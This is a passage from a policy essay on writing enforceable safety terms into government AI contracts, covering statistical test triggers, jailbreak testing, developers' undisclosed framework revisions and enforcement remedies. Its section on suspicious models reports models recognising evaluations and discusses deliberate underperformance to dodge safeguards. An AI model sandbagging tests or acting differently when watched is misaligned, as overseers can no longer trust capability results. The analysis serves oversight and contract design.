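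As written, the clause refers to 50 of these 100 tasks, so a developer could rightly object that a score of 46 leaves nothing to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider group of questions they represent. The second is less certain, but it is the one the agency cares about, because real attackers won't limit themselves to Test Set A. The contract has to state which one the trigger uses.

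The interval is also too narrow if the tasks resemble each other. Suppose Test Set A contains 20 groups of five tasks, each group built around one technique, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group. The 100 tasks then provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval around 46% widens to about 29%–63%. Running the same 100 tasks ten times would reduce the random variation between runs, but it wouldn't be equivalent to running 1,000 different tasks, because the agency would still know nothing about techniques the set leaves out.

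An acceptance test that accounts for statistical uncertainty can end without a clear verdict. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models against Australian clinical policy and gives a "pass" or "fail" only when the score's whole uncertainty interval is on one side of the threshold. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 questions right, or 92.7%. Its interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0% and the threshold was 95%, so the verdict was "undecided". At the same score, the benchmark would need about 350 questions to show that the model was below the threshold. Two answer-key errors among the questions it got right would have been enough to change the verdict to "fail".

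The benchmark's threshold was originally 90%. Its creators raised it when they already knew earlier results, and they disclosed this as a limitation. In a contract, the same change would probably start a dispute, which is another reason to settle the rule before award.

### Safeguards and attackers who adapt

Small samples are also a problem for safeguards, where the agency hopes to see few failures or none. Suppose the laboratory sends 300 independent attack requests to the filter and it blocks them all. The true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a filter with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 300:

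(1 − 0.01)<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05

To rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the laboratory would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to the 95% standard for Test Set B. If the set had 300 requests, a filter that missed 15 would block exactly 95%. But to show with 95% confidence that the filter's true blocking rate was at least 95%, the laboratory could allow only eight misses. The simple formula used above for the 46% score works poorly for rates this close to 0 or 100%. For that reason, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of AI in cancer care, uses the Wilson interval instead, and a test plan could too.

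A more serious problem is that attackers learn from their attempts. Even without learning, someone who makes 300 independent attempts against a filter with a 1% failure rate has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A real attacker would probably do better by studying which requests came close and changing the next one. Once a jailbreak works, the attacker can reuse and share it, so the next 300 requests might all succeed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that statistical arguments about safety depend on assumptions such as independence and stable conditions. An attacker who adapts violates both of these assumptions.

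For this threat, a better measure is how long skilled testers need to find a general way past the safeguards. AISI found that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, so no developer could honestly sign a contract that required a filter nobody could bypass. A 200-hour jailbreak test, like the one in the rewrite of "sufficiently minimize", is achievable and checkable, although the result depends on who does the testing.

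### Saturated tests and suspicious models

Capability tests often give inconclusive results. Such results led several developers to add safeguards as a precaution in 2025, and Anthropic cited this uncertainty when it loosened its policy.

The most realistic tests are long and expensive, so testers run them only a few times, which leaves the model's success rate uncertain. In May 2026, AISI tried a version of Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. It broke through one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The 95% Wilson intervals for the success rates are about 31%–83% and 11%–60%. Both include 50%, so these results could not settle whether the model had crossed a 50% trigger in a contract. Even one success shows that the model can complete the attack, so the trigger for a test this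 hard should probably be a single success.

No earlier model had solved the second network, but one did only a month after Mythos first appeared. A test is saturated once the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. A trigger can still work the first time, since a score of 98 is well above 50. But if the next model scores 99, the agency won't know whether the danger has grown a little or a lot, and it may need stronger safeguards than the four in the contract.

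Karnofsky anticipated this problem in his *Sketch*, where he proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. One example is having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test would remain to show that. He argued that developers should then act as though there is a strong possibility that the model has it.

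Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes recent pre-release testing in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one alignment test. 凤凰网科技 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's testing, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

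The 96% figure comes from a test of behavior, so it doesn't show that the model hid any ability. A model can also consider whether it is being tested and still perform as well as it can. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. But cheema found little or no information on how the choices changed, or by how much.

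Deliberate underperformance would be the worst case for a capability trigger. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes how a model that recognizes an attempt to elicit its abilities might hide them to avoid extra safeguards or being withheld from release. Under the fictional clause, a model that solved 40 tasks and deliberately failed 20 others would appear safely below the trigger by any rule in the table. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal this, because it accounts only for chance.

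Reading the model's reasoning might reveal deliberate underperformance, but less reliably than before. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model. A laboratory should report any sign of test awareness, as NAAIMES recommends, but finding none in the written reasoning is only weak evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

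### Terms for doubtful results

The agency can deal with much of this doubt in advance by adding four paragraphs to the fictional clause:

> 10. The laboratory gives the model five attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Before the test, the laboratory spends at least 80 hours improving its prompts and tools on a separate practice set. The developer switches off the model's refusals and filters for the test.
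>
> 11. A model meets the trigger in paragraph 3 if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, calculated as the test plan requires, is at least 50%.
>
> 12. A result is inconclusive if the laboratory has valid results for fewer than 95 tasks, could not complete the required preparation, or finds signs that the model held back. Paragraphs 4 and 5 then apply as if the model had met the trigger on the report's date. After an inconclusive result or a score below 50, the developer may pay for one further test on new tasks. The laboratory combines all valid results, and if they are conclusive and below the trigger, paragraphs 4 and 5 stop applying.
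>
> 13. If a model solves at least 90 tasks, the laboratory uses the next test set listed in the contract, with its own trigger, from the next scheduled test. Paragraphs 4 and 5 continue to apply until a model scores below that trigger.

Paragraph 10 sets a minimum for elicitation that the contracting officer can check from the laboratory's timesheets and logs. Meeting the minimum can't guarantee good work, since a careless team could spend 80 hours on poor prompts. The agency could have a second laboratory try some of the failed tasks, and treat the first result as inconclusive if the second laboratory solves more than a few. The best-of-five rule also raises scores, so the agency has to account for this when it sets the trigger value.

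Under paragraph 11, doubt counts against the developer. That seems reasonable here because the response is limited and reversible, while a missed capability could harm people who have no say in the contract. If the response were termination of the contract, an agency might reasonably prefer to use the score alone. Bidders can see the rule before they set a price, and some will charge more because of it.

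Paragraph 12 sets in advance what happens after an inconclusive test. OpenAI could decide this for itself with GPT-5.3-Codex. The limit on retesting matters because results near the trigger depend partly on chance. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) makes this point about factory acceptance tests, where a process exactly at the required standard passes only about half the time. If the contract used the score alone and let the developer submit the best of three tests, a model with a true rate of 50% would score below the trigger about 84% of the time.

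Suppose the model solves 46 of the first 100 tasks. The developer pays for 900 more, and the model solves 414 of them. The combined result is 460 of 1,000, the upper end of the interval is 49%, and the restrictions end. The developer still has a small advantage, because it will ask for a second test only after a result it dislikes. It also has to find 900 new tasks of similar difficulty, which could be slow and expensive.

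Paragraph 13 works only if someone has prepared a harder test set to follow Test Set A. The laboratory can compare scores on the two sets by running the same older models on both. If a model that scored 50 on Test Set A scores 20 on the harder set, 20 is a sensible starting point for the new trigger. The laboratory may eventually be unable to write a harder set, and the agency would then have to keep the safeguards permanently or rely on a different kind of evidence.

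One such test compares how people do on a task with and without the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a draft guide to such tests on November 24, with comments open until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) These tests are closer to the real question for biological weapons, but they need many volunteers and are hard to repeat for every new model.

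None of the four paragraphs reliably catches a model that hides its ability and leaves no sign of doing so. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case that had the same problem. If the system could underperform on purpose, every statement about its capability would contain an error that nobody could measure, so the case relied on controls that would work however capable the system was.

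From the first day, the fictional agency can require identity checks and two-person approval for access to the weights, because these are fairly cheap. The strict filter and the 24-hour reviews cost more and interrupt legitimate work, so the agency may still want to make them depend on a test, even though a low score might be wrong.

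## Keeping the duty fixed when the framework or the model changes

The fictional clause writes out each safeguard in full. A shorter clause could say only that "the developer follows its published frontier safety framework", but the developer could then change its duties by editing the framework on its website. A board might decide that the phrase meant the version in force at signing, but "published" could also mean the version on the website today. If the contract adds "as updated from time to time", the current version applies. A promise that one side can rewrite at will is close to the illusory promise in *Ridge Runner*.

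A one-year contract can easily outlast both the framework and the model that the agency evaluated. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework in less than five months, and hosted models change too, sometimes several times a year.

Suppose the drafter had shortened the third safeguard to "the developer reviews sessions as its published framework requires". At award, the framework requires a human to review every flagged session within 24 hours. On June 1, 2027, the developer announces a new version of the framework, effective July 1, which it describes as "an upgrade to session review". Under the new version, an AI reviewer will check every session, flagged or not, within ten minutes, and staff will look at serious cases "as appropriate".

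The change may be an upgrade, since the AI reviewer would see attacks that the monitoring system failed to flag. But a human would no longer have to review anything, and nobody would learn that from the announcement.

### How much developers disclose about their revisions

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions, such as changelogs or blog posts. Seven developers had at least two labeled versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions from these seven and traced 710 commitments.

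For each change that affected what a commitment required, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn about it. Sometimes the explanation identified the change, and sometimes it left the change out altogether. In between were partial cases, where it named the subject but not what had changed or in which direction. The strict measure counts partial cases as unidentified, while the lenient measure doesn't:

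strict rate = (left out + partial) / all material changes = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = left out / all material changes = 118 / 392 = 30%

The fictional announcement would be a partial case, because it mentions session review but not the end of guaranteed human review. The strict measure is more useful to a contracting officer, who can't decide whether to object if she knows only that session review has changed. Both figures cover the eight pairs for which the developer published an explanation. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

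Zhu found that 75% of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed the commitment, counting a few that moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks as a whole didn't shrink by that much. Zhu counts a change that strengthens a commitment in some ways and weakens it in others, like the fictional one, as a weakening. Without those changes, the share is 70%. A weaker commitment isn't always a worse one, since a developer may drop a test that is no longer informative. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell this kind of adaptation from a loosening of standards unless the developer publishes a list of changes with justifications.

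On the strict measure, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. When Google DeepMind updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, for example, it identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings in its list of updates. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Developers were about equally likely to mention the subject of either kind of change, but less likely to make clear that they had weakened something.

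Only Zhu and AI models coded the changes, which is the study's main limitation. A version of Claude helped with the first pass, and other runs and versions of Claude did the checks. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study.) Two models that recoded a sample agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. They agreed less closely on whether the developer had identified a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

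The lenient rate is especially sensitive to this judgment. It was 53% before Zhu rechecked the disputed cases and moved about 80 changes from "left out" to "partial". The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it's fairly safe to conclude that developers leave a large share of changes unclear.

As Zhu notes, neither California nor the EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to list every commitment it changed, so an agency that wants such a list has to require it in the contract. California requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification to its framework, and the Code requires a changelog that covers how and why the framework changed.

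### A change notice with six questions

Zhu treats a change as material if it affects at least one of six aspects of a commitment. A drafter can turn them into a form that the developer fills in for every commitment it changes. For the fictional revision, the form would look like this:

| Aspect | Question | Old version | New version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, users or sessions does the duty cover? | Flagged sessions | All sessions | Stronger |
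| Trigger | What sets off the duty, and what is the deadline? | A flag; 24 hours | The end of any session; ten minutes | Stronger |
| Actor | Who does or checks the work? | A human reviewer | An AI reviewer, with staff for serious cases | Weaker |
| Strength of obligation | Is the action mandatory? | Human review is mandatory | Human review "as appropriate" | Weaker |
| Disclosure | Who receives the results, and when? | The customer, one business day after a confirmed attack | Same | Unchanged |
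| Consequence | What must follow a bad result? | The developer locks the account | Same | Unchanged |

The developer should also send a redline, a copy of the framework that marks every edit. In one Anthropic revision that came with a redline, Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, while the two written summaries left two of them unclear. But a redline marks a spelling correction the same way as a dropped safeguard, and it doesn't always show whether a duty has become stronger or weaker. The form supplies that information, and the agency can use the redline to check that the form is complete.

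A version number isn't enough to identify the old text. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an edited file under the same version number. The edit deleted words from the scope statement, so the framework no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so outsiders can't compare its changelog with those texts. The agency should keep its own copy and record the file's hash, a short code that is calculated from the file's contents and changes if anyone edits them.

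### Choosing which text binds the developer

GSA already has a rule for software licenses that change after award. Under GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2026), a vendor can revise its license terms on its own only if the revision isn't material. A revision is material if it changes the government's rights or obligations, raises prices, lowers the level of service or limits another government right in the contract. Material revisions need a contract modification that both sides agree to. GSA explained when it adopted the current wording in 2018 that the terms at award take precedence over inconsistent terms the vendor later adopts on its own.

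This rule may not protect a safety duty. A framework probably doesn't count as a license term unless the license incorporates it. Even then, a developer might argue that dropping a biological weapons test affects neither the agency's rights nor its service. So the drafter should write a separate rule based on the six questions.

There are four main ways to do this. The table shows how each would treat the fictional revision, with the unprotected wording in the first row for comparison:

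| Wording | Text that applies on July 1 | What the contracting officer has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow your published framework" | Probably the new one | Nothing | The developer decides alone |
| Dated copy attached | The old one | Nothing | Even a good replacement needs a contract change |
| Updates allowed if no weaker | Disputed | Prove that the new text is weaker | Some changes go both ways |
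| Contracting officer's consent | The old one, until she signs | Decide on every change | Slow, and a lot of work |
| Itemized list with a right to object | The new one, unless she objects in time | Read the list and respond | A missed deadline lets a weaker duty through |

A dated copy of the framework gives the most certainty, but the drafter has to check where it ranks among the contract's parts. When those parts conflict, GSA's standard terms rank the schedule of supplies and services first, the vendor's license terms fourth, and attachments eighth. A license that lets the developer change its safety practices at any time could therefore override the attached framework. The drafter can avoid this by putting the duty to follow the dated copy in the schedule. GSA's June draft of its AI clause did the same for its own requirements, over the objections of the Coalition for Common Sense in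 Government Procurement.

A "no weaker" rule would probably start an argument over the fictional revision. The developer would correctly point out that it now reviews every session, and the agency would correctly reply that no human has to review any of them. In Zhu's data, 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or about one in six, strengthened the commitment in some ways and weakened it in others. The contract could treat a change as weaker if it is weaker on any of the six questions, which would settle the argument but also rule out some trades that both sides want.

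Consent avoids the problem because the contracting officer can weigh the gains against the losses. GSA's *Changes in commercial supplier agreements* already requires something similar for license terms, where contracting officers must consider the effect on the government's rights, negotiate if necessary and keep a current copy on file. But approving every change in a long framework would take an officer a lot of time. Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 alone involved 86 material changes by Zhu's count. So the contract should bind the developer only to the sections the agency needs, which the index in the developer's offer already identifies.

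A right to object takes less work, so it suits small changes. It would be risky for the fictional revision, because if the officer were on leave and missed the deadline, the guarantee of human review would end without anyone at the agency agreeing to it.

The agency can combine these approaches by adding three paragraphs to the fictional clause:

> 14. The developer follows the indexed sections of the attached framework, dated January 4, 2027. A later version changes the developer's duties under this contract only as paragraphs 15 and 16 allow.
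>
> 15. At least 20 business days before a new version takes effect, the developer delivers a redline and a completed change notice for each indexed commitment that the new version changes.
>
> 16. If a change makes a commitment stronger on at least one of the six questions and weaker on none, the change applies from the new version's effective date unless the contracting officer objects within 15 business days of receiving the notice. Any other change applies only after both parties sign a modification. A change that the notice omits does not apply to this contract.

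The notice shows a weaker duty on two questions, so paragraph 16 requires the developer to keep its human reviewers for this agency until the officer signs. If the developer had left those two rows out, the change wouldn't apply at all. This gives the developer a reason to complete the notice honestly that it doesn't have when it writes a blog post.

The objection period has to be in the contract from the start. Under the FAR's standard commercial terms, the parties can change a contract only by written agreement, so both sides have to agree at award on what the officer's later silence will mean.

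### Frozen text and real improvements

If the attached text is a minimum, developers can add new safety methods during the contract. This answers much of the objection they might raise, that safety methods improve quickly and a contract signed in January could make them keep an outdated one in December. The fictional developer, for example, can start using its AI reviewer on June 1 without asking anyone, as long as humans keep reviewing the flagged sessions.

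The objection is stronger when a new method would replace an old one. Paying for both kinds of review could be expensive, and staff who think their work is pointless may do it badly. In that case, the agency can ask the laboratory to run its planted-session test on the AI reviewer as a trial. If the AI reviewer catches 39 of the 40 attacks, against the 36 the clause requires, and raises few false alarms, the officer has a good reason to sign the modification. She might still require a human to look at every session the AI reviewer classes as an attack.

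A trial can't test every improvement, because some commitments have no measurable result. Whether a board committee or a chief safety officer should approve releases is a judgment call, and the contracting officer may not be well placed to make it. She could also refuse a change just because refusing is safer for her career. The contract should give her 20 business days to answer a request and require her to explain any refusal in writing. If the contract has option years, the agency can also review the attached version before renewing.

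The most serious problem would arise if many agencies attached their own copies of the framework separately. If 40 agencies attached copies from different dates, a developer might have to maintain several versions of the same safety process, and its engineers would spend time keeping old procedures running. A government-wide clause with one attached version, updated on a fixed schedule, would avoid most of this duplication. Until such a clause exists, an agency should attach as little of the framework as it can.

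### Which model updates need a new test

Paragraph 2 of the fictional clause requires a laboratory test before any "successor" enters service. A completely new model is clearly a successor, but a developer could argue that a retrained or compressed version of the current one isn't.

If a model is below the "high" threshold, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for versions that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning it (training it further), distilling it (using it to train a smaller model) or quantizing it (compressing it by storing its numbers less precisely). Zhu found no mention of this rule in the framework's accompanying changelog. The exemption makes sense for quantization, which is unlikely to make a model better at hacking, but it's harder to defend for fine-tuning, because a developer could train a model specifically on cyberattacks.

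For the fictional purchase, the agency could sort updates as follows. A short test means one attempt at each task in Test Set A:

| Update | Test before acceptance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or further training of the current one | Full Test Set A | Training can add hacking ability |
| New tools, more computing power per task, or several copies working together | Full Test Set A | The same model can do more with better support |
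| Compressed version of a tested model | Short test | Extra ability is unlikely but possible |
| New host or server settings | Short test | The same model can perform differently on another service |
| New filter or monitoring settings, while the safeguards apply | Test Set B and planted sessions | Test Set A runs with the filters off |
| Return to a version the agency has already accepted, with the same tools and settings | None | The laboratory has tested it |
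| New screen layout or billing system | None | The model and its tools stay the same |

The laboratory gives the updated model a short test and compares its score with the original model's score on first attempts. If the updated model solves over 14 more tasks, the laboratory runs the full test. Two runs of an unchanged model would rarely differ by that much. The short test could miss smaller gains, but the six-month test might find them.

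The six-month test also matters because small updates add up. Anthropic's old policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The South Korean company Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Both companies later dropped these triggers, Zhu found, but a test date in the contract would have stayed in force.

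The laboratory also needs enough time for a full test, which includes 80 hours of preparation and up to ten business days to deliver the report. This could fit into the 30 days of side-by-side access that GSA's clause aims for, but probably not into the 15 days for a minor version. The contract should therefore require 30 days for any update that needs a full test, even if the developer labels it minor.

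An urgent security fix can't wait that long. The June draft of GSA's clause dealt with this by requiring 30 days' notice of planned material changes but immediate notice of emergency ones, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe. The fictional clause could use the suspension it already has:

> 17. An update that requires a test enters the agency's service only after the contracting officer accepts the laboratory's report. The developer may install an urgent security fix earlier, with immediate notice. Whenever an untested update is in service, the developer keeps the function off until the contracting officer accepts the report.

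With this paragraph, agency staff can get the fix the same day and keep using the model for everything except the function that runs network tools.

Finally, the agency needs to know when the model changes. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to the notice periods in the June draft because a contractor that uses someone else's model often learns of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. The coalition asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knows about or could reasonably discover. That's a fair limit for a reseller, but the developer always knows when it changes its own model, so it should commit to giving notice in its undertaking to the agency.

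The agency can also ask the model the same 50 harmless questions every week. A sudden shift in the answers would be a good reason to ask for the deployment log, though it wouldn't prove that the developer had replaced the model, because answers vary anyway. The contract should entitle the agency to that log and require it to list every model version used in the agency's service.

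## Whether agencies would enforce checkable terms, and what such terms leave out

With a well-drafted clause and complete records, a contracting officer can prove that the developer broke its promise, but she may still prefer to do nothing. Her agency needs the model, she has other contracts to manage, and a formal dispute could take up months of her time.

### Remedies under the contract

The table lists her main options, from mildest to most severe.

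| Remedy | What the contracting officer does | What may hold her back |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a deliverable | Returns the record with reasons | The developer may send one weak correction after another |
| Withhold payment | Pays less, or nothing, for work that doesn't conform | The government may owe interest if she was wrong |
| Send a cure notice | Gives the developer a stated time, often ten days, to fix the failure | She has to be ready to act when the time runs out |
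| Suspend use | Tells agency staff to stop using the function | The agency loses a tool and may still owe the fee |
| Decline an option year | Lets the contract end on schedule | She may have to wait months, then find a replacement |
| Terminate for cause | Ends the contract because of the breach | She has to prove the breach, and a replacement may cost more |

Under the codified FAR, a contracting officer must send a cure notice before terminating a commercial contract for anything except late delivery. If a board later finds that she lacked good cause, the government owes the developer roughly what it would have owed for ending the contract for convenience. Declining an option is easier because she doesn't have to prove a breach.

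An agency that waits to enforce a term can lose its right to do so. In *DeVito v. United States* (1969), a contractor missed a delivery date and the government let it keep working for weeks. The Court of Claims held that the government had given up its right to terminate the contract over that missed date.

Tillipman points out that under an "other transaction" outside the FAR, even termination rights exist only if the parties negotiated them. The drafter therefore has to write in every remedy the agency might want.

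### The False Claims Act

The most severe financial remedy comes from a statute. Under it, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money generally owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

A breach alone isn't fraud. A developer that accurately reports that its filter blocks 91% of attack requests hasn't deceived the agency, even if the contract requires a higher rate. The False Claims Act could apply if the developer bills for a service that includes human review of flagged sessions and knows that nobody is reviewing them.

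In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court explained when that kind of silence counts as fraud. A Massachusetts clinic billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, for treating a teenager who later died of a seizure. According to her mother and stepfather, only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. The Court held that a bill can be false because it is a half-truth. The clinic's billing codes named specific services, which implied that qualified staff had provided them.

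The undisclosed violation must also be material, meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay. The Court called this standard "demanding". The government's lawyers argued that a violation was material whenever it would entitle the agency to refuse payment. They accepted that this would cover a health care contractor that used foreign staplers when its contract required American ones, and the Court rejected the argument. But a company that sells the government guns that don't shoot can't defend itself by saying the contract never required them to shoot.

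Labeling a duty a "condition of payment", as the Energy Department's AI clause does, is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence that the duty is material. An agency's conduct can matter more. If it pays a claim in full while knowing about a violation, the Court considers that "very strong evidence" that the requirement wasn't material, because materiality depends on whether the truth would have affected the payment, and the agency knew the truth and paid anyway.

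Suppose the fictional developer leaves the function on after March 31, and the contracting officer, who knows about the 91%, pays every invoice in full until September. The government would find it very hard to base a fraud case on the filter. If the officer later discovered that the developer had also invented entries in its session-review log, the developer could argue that an agency so relaxed about the filter wouldn't have cared about the log either. The officer could protect the government's position by reducing the payments and writing to the developer that the agency still insists on 95%.

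Under the False Claims Act, the Supreme Court treats it as strong evidence that a requirement is not material if the government regularly pays a particular type of claim despite knowing the requirement was violated, and has signaled no change in position. If 40 agencies used the same safety clause and most of them kept paying despite known violations, an agency that tried to enforce it could have a weaker case.

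### What auditors have found

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which buys under its own rules, had a $300 million IT support contract with the kind of terms that supporters of checkable duties want. The FDIC Office of Inspector General examined it in *Oversight of the Infrastructure Support Services Contract* (2026). The contract began with 75 performance measures, and the contractor had to deduct credits for missed measures from its monthly invoice. Credits for the most important measures could reach 12% of the monthly charge. For the others, the credit was $10,000 if the contractor missed at least 20% of them in a month, and $20,000 if it missed at least 40%.

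From June 2021 to July 2024, the contractor reported no results for 24 of the 28 less critical measures and gave no credits for missing them. One of these measures required it to analyze the cause of any failure within five days. It reported ten failures in 2022 and didn't finish the analyses until January 31, 2023. The FDIC also signed a contract modification that paused reporting on the less critical measures and temporarily suspended its right to remedies for them.

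After the auditors raised these problems, the FDIC restored the reporting and dropped 19 measures that it considered obsolete or impossible to measure. In a later summary, the FDIC Office of Inspector General (2026) reported $2 million that the agency could put to better use, which the audit had linked to uncollected credits. The office still lists recovering or accounting for the credits as an open recommendation. The deductions were supposed to be automatic, but they depended on the contractor to report its own failures and on FDIC staff to check.

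The Energy Department had the opposite problem. Contractors that clean up its nuclear sites run their own systems for finding and correcting safety failures, much as an AI developer runs its own framework. *DOE Contracting* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined three sites. Two field offices had judged these systems effective, but neither had defined "effective". At one of the two, the contractor reviewed a sample of 33 serious issues and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them. At the other, the contractor recorded 15 radiological events in eight months. An official told GAO that the system could be seen as effective because it exposed the trend, or ineffective because it took 15 events to do so.

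GAO found that the department had not used its contracts to hold any of the three contractors accountable for these systems, and it recommended specific, measurable criteria. That supports the case for checkable terms, although the FDIC had such terms and still didn't enforce them. The department's sites do sometimes take severe measures. At Los Alamos, a breakdown in staff training led to a stop-work order that delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days.

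Even when an agency punishes a contractor, other agencies may not hear about it. Smith (2024) reported in *GAO Finds Inconsistencies in Contractor Performance Reporting Compliance* that agencies have been inconsistent about recording contractors' performance and conduct in the shared federal database.

Auditors tend to pick contracts where they expect problems, and GAO's three sites were not a representative sample, so this evidence doesn't show how often agencies fail to act on a breach.

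### Cybersecurity settlements

The government has had more success with cybersecurity duties. A standard defense clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires "adequate security" for systems that hold certain defense information. That phrase is vague, but contractors must also implement a published list of controls, NIST SP 800-171, and write a security plan for each system. The Justice Department relies heavily on these specific requirements in its cases.

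In the case behind the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, Raytheon allegedly had no security plan for an internal system it used on 29 contracts and subcontracts. Starks (2026) reports in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* that missing plans were also an issue at ILC, an aerospace company that allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud provider without proper safeguards. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) concerned a failure to follow the NIST list.

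Other cases involved false scores. Defense contractors grade themselves against the NIST list on a scale from −203 to 110. LOGZONE, a small Navy contractor, gave itself a 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors gave it −170, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* describes a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that didn't exist. The department alleged that submitting a score was a condition of winning the contracts, and that the lab involved had run no antivirus software until December 2021. Former employees' explanation, which Arnold & Porter's *Schools Back in Session* (2025) quotes from the complaint, was that researchers who brought in a lot of money were "star quarterbacks" and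 could ignore the rules.

| Contractor | Settlement | Period of alleged violations | Who exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILC | $13 million, November 2026 | 2018–2024 | Former cybersecurity director, who receives $2.35 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, 2025 | 2015–2021 | Former engineering director, who receives $1.51 million |
| Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million, September 2026 | 2020–2023 | Former employee, who receives $375,823 |
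| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | Until December 2021 | Two former cybersecurity staff, who share $201,250 |
| LOGZONE | $507,144, June 2026 | 2021–2025 | Government assessors |

In another whistleblower case, a defense contractor settled for $4.6 million in March 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Companies also sometimes report themselves. Aero Turbine did, and received credit for cooperating, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

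These cases settled, so no court decided whether the violations were material. They still suggest that the government can recover money for breach of a technical duty when it can point to a missing plan or a false score. The fictional clause would produce similar evidence. An engineer at the developer who knew that nobody was reviewing sessions could compare the log with what she had seen, and the law would reward her for coming forward.

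This kind of enforcement is far too slow, though, to protect against a dangerous model. The Honeywell whistleblower sued in March 2022, and according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), the parties settled in August 2026. Honeywell paid about $2 million, which was 2.1 times the $972,628 that the agreement classed as restitution. A payment of that size would barely affect a large AI developer.

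### Cybersecurity as a model for AI

*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treated cybersecurity procurement as a blueprint for AI. Because so many large companies sell to the government, its cybersecurity framework had become a "de facto standard" worldwide. But the paper found that the government had struggled to decide how far to trust suppliers' own assessments, and that audits were expensive. It recommended auditing only the riskier systems, using outside auditors but leaving final approval to the government, and training acquisition staff in AI risk.

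President Trump has since revoked the Biden order that prompted the study. The concern about trust looks well founded, because LOGZONE's score was 280 points lower when someone else graded it. The Pentagon has finalized its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, which requires outside assessments for some contractors.

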